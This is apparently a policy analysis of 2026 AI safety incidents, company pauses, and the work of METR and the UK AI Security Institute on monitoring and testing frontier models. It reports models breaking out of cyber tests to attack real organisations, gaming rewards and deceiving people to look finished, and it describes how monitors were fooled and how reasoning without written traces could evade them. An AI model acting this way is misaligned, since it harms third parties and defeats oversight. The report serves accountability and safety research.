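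Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted smaller training runs and tests to provide more evidence of alignment and confirm that its safeguards worked. It did not say publicly how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether a restart meets the standard the company had in mind in August.

The clearest change is that OpenAI now expects staff who receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop a suspicious run. Under the new rule, staff have to justify letting the activity continue, much as a safety case presumes that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so an agent could continue for about an hour after the monitor first detects something.

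In late August, OpenAI was still deciding who could make larger decisions, such as approving a restart. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, makes recommendations to executives, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices. On-call staff can stop an experiment, but the published documents do not give any safety body a veto over resuming it.

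OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors did not cover these tests at the time. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors it used in its investigation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI used in July. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to the training runs and tests described above.

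### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

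The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. While looking for fictional targets, the models attacked real ones. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped without prompting when it concluded that the target was real.

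Anthropic found it encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The way Anthropic found the incidents also offers little reassurance, because nobody there or at Irregular noticed the earliest one, from April, for about three months.

A fourth incident, in January, predated the others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the first search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and learned that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also gained access to a real system. Preparing for METR's review therefore improved the evidence before METR published any findings. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for an outside investigation.

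Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only weak evidence that the method works, because a method that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

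All four came from tests by one partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations. That conclusion fits Anthropic's admission that its spring security work had overlooked tests run by outsiders, but it does not explain OpenAI's July incident, which began in OpenAI's own systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the same day that two outside testers had found its models acting beyond the limits of their tests.

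### What Anthropic paused over the summer

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company stopped and what it did before resuming.

| Work | Length of pause | What Anthropic required before resuming | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Brief | A live monitor that blocks escape attempts, a scan of recent tests and stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes | Running |
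| Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Until partners had new rules | Partners check the sandbox, confirm that tasks can be solved, state the limits clearly and monitor live | Running |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | A similar live monitor, with manual review for some | Most reinforcement learning running; some high-risk environments still paused |

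Anthropic resumed most of this work before the outside review was complete. That was defensible for tests, which the company needs in order to know what its models can do. It was riskier for training, because Anthropic had not finished investigating why the models behaved as they did.

On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By 31 August, it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. This change matters for the decision to resume because closing an internet connection solves an operational problem but does not change what a model has learned.

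To study the causes of the incidents, Anthropic trained a model in 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating or could have rewarded it. In simulations, the resulting model attacked its developer's systems and those of outsiders. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations. The experiment shows that extensive training in flawed environments can cause such behaviour, but not how much such training contributed to the real incidents.

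Anthropic was already worried about such environments. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and required every repaired one to pass a new review. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use too long. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had also taken a real warning too lightly.

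### What members of Congress could not learn

Anthropic did not say who had ordered its July stop or who could have prevented the restart. On 10 August, members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to ask how the company handled such incidents. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions.

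An outsider would need answers to several open questions to judge Anthropic's decisions. Casar still did not know how often the company's internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, or which internal systems such a model could reach. Anthropic had not fully explained its rules for telling executives, affected organisations and the government about an incident. It had also not said whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen suspicious activity before 23 July, or who was responsible for checking the network logs.

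Casar also asked what period the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. It had found the missing transcripts in August, but it is unclear from its account whether it knew about the fourth incident when it replied to Casar on the 24th.

Anthropic had reason to withhold some material because the transcripts could expose the organisations its models had attacked. That reason does not apply to questions about escalation rules or who checked the logs. Anthropic had promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and to release more when it could. Casar pointed out that OpenAI had already published a full technical report, and asked Anthropic to commit to one of similar depth and to give a date.

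### The exact scope of Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November, three months after Anthropic had resumed most of its paused training, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing further delays. He described the delay to the next model as proactive, not as a response to a particular incident. The measures cover different stages of a model's life cycle, though news reports tended to treat them as one pause.

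| Measure | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When Anthropic considers its filters against misuse good enough; no date |
| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's staff | Described as a delay for more testing, monitoring and controls |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model | January at the earliest, after a delay of at least six weeks |
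| Waiting period, on trial | Using new frontier models to help train later ones | After 14 days |

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) makes clear that the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead links the six weeks to the release pause. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and may extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied.

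Customers can still use Anthropic's existing models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The release pause covers only "general" release, so its wording would not obviously prevent the company from giving a new model to selected partners. Some of them already have access to Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The pause does not halt research either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to move more slowly.

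Anthropic has also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to employees'. Their work could answer some of Casar's questions, but only if they can publish what they find.

### Which decisions followed a rule

OpenAI came closer to following a rule it had set in advance. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that threshold. Thresholds should work this way, particularly when a test cannot give a precise answer.

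The framework explains only part of what OpenAI did. OpenAI locked away the research model before it reached its conclusion about Astra, and it wrote many of the conditions for restarting work while the work was paused. It said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although its post of 18 August gives that incident as one of two reasons for the change. Because these accounts differ, it is hard to tell how much the threshold alone would have achieved.

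Anthropic had no comparable rule, because in February it had dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that a board member defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to committing the company in advance. Anthropic's pauses in July and November were therefore executive decisions. They show that a company may pause without a binding rule, but Anthropic could also have chosen to continue.

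Some improvisation was unavoidable, because few rules written in 2025 would have mentioned agents that leave messages for one another on a software service. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that companies need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

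These views are compatible if companies set the standard beforehand and let the length of the pause vary. Anthropic did this in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic has not published an equivalent standard for the misuse filters delaying its new releases. Without one, its executives will have to decide what counts as good enough while every week of delay loses them customers or slows their research.

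### What the slowdowns cost

OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a total. The only useful figure it has given is that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI will need this extra computing power for as long as it continues monitoring, whereas a two-week pause is a one-time loss. The company also moved staff to security and alignment, and delayed the release of Astra.

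Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei considers the six-week training delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead.

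Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day the pause was announced. This does not prove that the pause was good for business because, as Nolan notes, rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, and the shares may have risen for reasons unconnected with safety. But the rise weakens the argument that a listed company cannot afford to announce a delay.

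### Two resignations and the companies' replies

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon believed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

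Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk. Amodei has replied to critics that a safety-focused company at the front of the field can raise standards for everyone. The waiting period in the November essay addresses some of the critics' concerns, although Anthropic's 14-day trial is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for the law.

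David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports wrote that month that OpenAI had replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Both statements could be true, since a company can pause training after an incident and still have a culture in which early warnings do not reach the right people.

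Robinson's work was close to the evidence behind OpenAI's public safety claims, so this testimony is worth taking seriously. But a general verdict on a company's culture is hard to check, and people who resign in protest are not representative of its staff. The incident records are more specific. They show a May warning that went no further and a June decision to let the test continue. One would expect such failures in a weak safety culture, though unclear responsibilities or overworked staff could also explain them.

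OpenAI had lost other experienced people by the time it announced its August pause. Axios reported that those who had left included OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams. Whatever their reasons for leaving, they were gone when OpenAI had to rewrite its rules for stopping and restarting dangerous work.

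## METR's repeated risk assessments of AI companies

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports and investigated the Hugging Face incident, but it has no legal power to inspect companies, so it has to persuade them to give it access. To continue this work, it also has to raise its own money and replace its tests as models become too capable for them.

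### Money, staff and access

METR's website lists 25 technical staff, along with operations and policy staff. Its funding comes mainly from donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does accept large amounts of free access to the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

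These rules mean that no developer can threaten to cut METR's funding. A developer can still withdraw access, without which METR could not do much of its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one.

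METR also competes with developers for staff. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". In spring 2026 it hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and other operations staff, and gave full-time jobs to some of the contractors who maintained its testing software (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)).

People who understand frontier models often have ties to the companies that build them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation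 had ended. That answers the concern about the investigation, but METR has continued to assess OpenAI and will have to manage the connection in later work. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Companies also have to trust METR with secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its unreleased models by codenames. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

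### Four companies in one assessment

METR used to test one model at a time, usually just before its release. METR (2025) says its interest in assessing the whole industry began with its work on OpenAI's GPT-5. A release is a poor time to look for the risks METR cares most about, because the company may have been using the model internally for months.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed companies instead of releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which appeared on 19 May.

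In the report, METR asks whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR divides this question into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

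To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks that try to measure a model's inclination to misbehave.

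The evidence on opportunity included an experiment at Anthropic. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and the models METR assessed could not work through long problems without writing their reasoning down. METR therefore inferred that current models would have great difficulty defeating the monitors.

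METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". It thereby warned readers not to rely on its conclusion for long, but it set no expiry date. The evidence also suggests that the argument about monitors would fail at once, however recent the report, if a developer built a model that could reason at length without writing anything down, or trained its models to produce harmless-looking reasoning.

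### Editorial control and the missing repeat

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR openly describes what it gave up in return. A company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the disclosure of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The assessment is therefore of little help to a customer or regulator who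 wants to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

The terms did not improve steadily after that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They began it before Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic announced on 15 October.

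| Assessment | What METR saw | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, published in May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information about their use | Redact its own information, but not approve the report |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, published in October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Redact or veto anything; Anthropic did neither |
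| Faster AI research at Anthropic, published in November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Readers of the November assessment could see little of METR's best evidence. In the May report, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. An evaluator with deeper access learns more of what a company most wants to keep from its competitors, so the public can end up seeing a smaller share of the evidence.

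METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but no second report appears to have come out by 5 December. METR's main assessments that autumn each covered one company. It examined OpenAI's monitoring in October and the pace of research at Anthropic in November. The public now has newer evidence about those two companies, but the evidence covering all four together is almost nine months old. It is probably out of date, since METR expected the risk to grow within months. The plan to repeat the exercise was tentative and needed four companies to agree again, so a delay would not break any commitment.

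### Renewing the time-horizon test

METR has had more success in renewing its best-known test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

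*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster. It does not show that a model can do half of any professional's two-hour jobs, because most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's contractors start with no background, so people who know a project well would often finish equivalent work faster.

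Testing one model takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks. The roughly 1,000 main runs should take a day, but they take longer because the software breaks or tasks need fixing. Several people then check suspicious runs, because a model that cheats can appear to have solved a task.

In January 2026, METR replaced the original task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

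| | Original set | January 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks that take a person eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5's time horizon | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Time for the longest horizons to double, since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent because METR had changed the test. Its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, which made progress since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new test measures a slightly different quantity. METR accepted this to get a better test, and published the old and new figures side by side.

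METR had also changed its testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two did significantly better with the old software, but the switch explained only a small part of the overall change. METR can make such comparisons only while the old models remain available. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because providers had withdrawn some of the others.

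The larger set soon became too easy as well. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. When the model fails very few, the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks, and the time a human would need for most of them is only a guess. Understanding AI reported a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Small choices in the analysis also affected the results more. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on older ones. In May, it began warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, so a model could improve a great deal without METR being able to say by how much.

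METR published another update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on tests of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

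These additions show weaknesses that a coding test would miss, but they take a lot of skilled labour. Timing three people on a month-long, full-time task would take three person-months, and experts have to grade open-ended work by hand. METR will probably have to rely more on estimates and opinions as models improve, so its newest figures may be less certain than its old ones even though the test is better.

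### Whether companies respond to outside findings

A better test improves safety only if somebody acts on the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models.

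The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that tests had revealed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, judged by the developers' own published standards. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding.

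They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86 per cent of warnings for which no public response was found. A developer may fix a problem quietly to avoid publicity, or may already have been working on it and see no reason to credit an outsider. Evaluators also report some problems privately before a release, and a study of published reports will miss any that stay private. Without a public response, however, evaluators do not know whether to test the problem again or move on, and customers cannot tell whether the hazard remains.

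Companies have responded to METR's work in ways that the study would have missed. Anthropic agreed to change its public Risk Report after METR criticised the argument about automated research, but this would improve the report's argument rather than add a safeguard. OpenAI extended its monitoring after METR and Redwood Research tested it, but their findings came out in October, after the study's cut-off.

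The Belfer Center study compares evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. As a modest first step, developers could respond publicly to each serious finding by a fixed date, even if they disagree with it. METR could ask for this in its agreements with companies, though a company could refuse to take part over the condition.

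### Whether to audit before the science is ready

In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their training, people in the industry were discussing how outsiders could audit compliance with safety policies or check promises to slow down. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a personal view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators who start with such verification put "the cart before the horse".

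An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to check it. Cotra argues that neither exists for loss of control. Companies describe their safety in terms too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

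Cotra expects the industry will eventually need shared standards, enforced everywhere. To write them, people first need to know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well that works. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to form hypotheses and look for evidence in many ways, as scientists do, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can.

Competitors could then copy methods that work, which legal and social barriers usually keep them from learning about in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help decide how to trade safety against speed. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra concedes that no investigation will be completely open, and that METR did not publish the prompts or code behind its report on the Hugging Face incident.

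METR's November assessment of Anthropic fell well short of this ideal. METR might have made more of the evidence public by insisting on fewer redactions, but Anthropic might then have shown METR less evidence.

Other researchers want to build the capacity to audit now. Brundage and colleagues, including METR's Chris Painter, argued for this in January. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published four days before Cotra's essay, recommends that developers begin hosting outside evaluators immediately. The evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear procedure for escalating serious problems. They would start by assessing how developers monitor their internal agents, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and how well aligned the models are.

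Evaluators can do much of this work without mature science. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which was a question of fact. Evaluators can also check which systems an agent is allowed to access, or whether a company's filters are running on every platform. Cotra's objection is much stronger for alignment, where an auditor could follow every procedure correctly and still have no good way to know what a model would do.

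Building the capacity for either kind of work also takes years. METR needed trained staff, secure systems and agreements with four companies before it could write the Frontier Risk Report, and it says it had no established template. If evaluators wait for agreed standards, they will not be ready when legislators require audits. GovAI's proposal for detailed quarterly reports would also produce some of the public evidence that Cotra wants.

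The two positions differ most over what an evaluator should promise. An evaluator can already publish details of attacks that a company's monitors missed. But if it certified that the company's models were aligned, customers and governments might rely on a judgement that nobody yet knows how to check.

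## The UK AI Security Institute as a standing public testing body

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. It is publicly funded, so it does not have to raise money from donors as METR does, but like METR, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

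### Staff, money and computing power

The Institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, recall in *Our First Year* that there was "no playbook" for such a body. They wanted it to work like a start-up inside government. Staff spent thousands of hours building sets of tests, and evaluated 16 models in the first year. After two years they had studied more than 30 systems, according to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025.

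AISI competes with AI companies for the same researchers. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but low for a leading AI company. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector.

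In 2025, AISI reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the Institute and £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory. The announcement followed security incidents that summer at AI companies and at AISI itself. The Institute can also use the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol.

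### Tests that staff can run again

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, software it built and released for anyone to use. Inspect handles work common to most evaluations, such as sending prompts, running an agent with tools and having another model grade the answers, so staff can run a stored test on a new model without rebuilding the test. Ilott and Leung note that other governments and some leading developers also use Inspect. In June 2026, AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations.

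Staff prepare each exercise before they have access to the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that they write down the method, the comparison scores and the expected form of the results, and that research directors and outside advisers review the plan. Once the model arrives, staff adjust prompts and tools but do not change the design. This "preregistration" saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to alter a test after seeing an awkward result. Staff also tune their prompts on one set of tasks and measure the model on another, because using the same tasks for both can exaggerate its abilities.

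A score means little without a comparison, so AISI also measures how well people do. It chooses experts or novices depending on who might cause the harm. It also has to decide how long participants get, whether they can use the internet and how to motivate them. Each choice affects the human score, so a later team needs a record of them to use the same baseline.

In some studies, people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, either with a model's help or with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are too slow for AISI to run on every topic. It uses them to work out what level of ability should cause concern, then checks later models for that level with cheaper automated tests.

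AISI designed three tiers of testing around the short time available before a release.

| Tier | When staff use it | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | To look quickly for problems in many areas | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2. Standard | When tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in ability | Tailored prompting, new attack methods, some expert testing | One to two weeks |
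| 3. Elevated | After a large jump in ability or a concerning tier 2 result | Full expert testing, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

This arrangement saves staff weeks of work on unremarkable models. But if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, staff don't run the further tests that might find it. AISI listed this as an open question. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out nearly all of a model's abilities.

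A model that needed all three tiers could take more than a month to test, and its developer might not wait that long. AISI considered doing most of the work on a similar model that was available earlier. This would give testers more time, but they would have to show that the results applied to the released model.

### An incident in the Institute's own tests

AISI's routine also contained a mistake that contributed to the incident it reported in August. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm but treats it as a serious incident.

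Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected runs out of 43. The model had internet access, which was then standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI has since ended that practice and strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring.

A standard set-up makes results comparable, but any flaw in it affects every test that uses it. Open internet access may have been tolerable when models were too weak to mount such an attack. An evaluator therefore has to reassess the safety of its test environment as models improve, just as it reassesses the difficulty of the tasks.

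On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the model's behaviour, so readers can compare the developer's account with one from a public body that had its own records.

### What a long series of tests shows

Because AISI tests many models in similar ways, it can measure how fast they are changing. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed about one in ten basic cybersecurity tasks that an apprentice could do in early 2024, and about half by late 2025. AISI also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

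In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that by May 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to five months, and that the newest models were well ahead of even that trend. The tasks models can complete become 5.3 times as long in a year if the doubling time is five months, compared with 2.8 times if it is eight. A government that had planned its defences around the eight-month estimate would have had much less time than it expected.

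The record on safeguards is more encouraging. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have hidden the improvement. The measure also depends on the testers' skill, so if they became better at finding jailbreaks between the two tests, the safeguards improved by more than the figure suggests.

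AISI has also measured how quickly open models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up with closed ones. It reports that recent open models performed on cybersecurity tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives governments a rough idea of how long they have between a closed model showing a dangerous ability and people being able to download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards.

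Like METR, AISI will find it harder to compare old and new results as it replaces tests that have become too easy.

### Models that suspect they are in a test

In May 2026, AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study drawing on 25 expert interviews. It then checked its own tests of unreleased models for signs that oversight was becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

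One of those properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. METR had relied on this need for written reasoning when it inferred in its spring report that models would struggle to defeat monitors.

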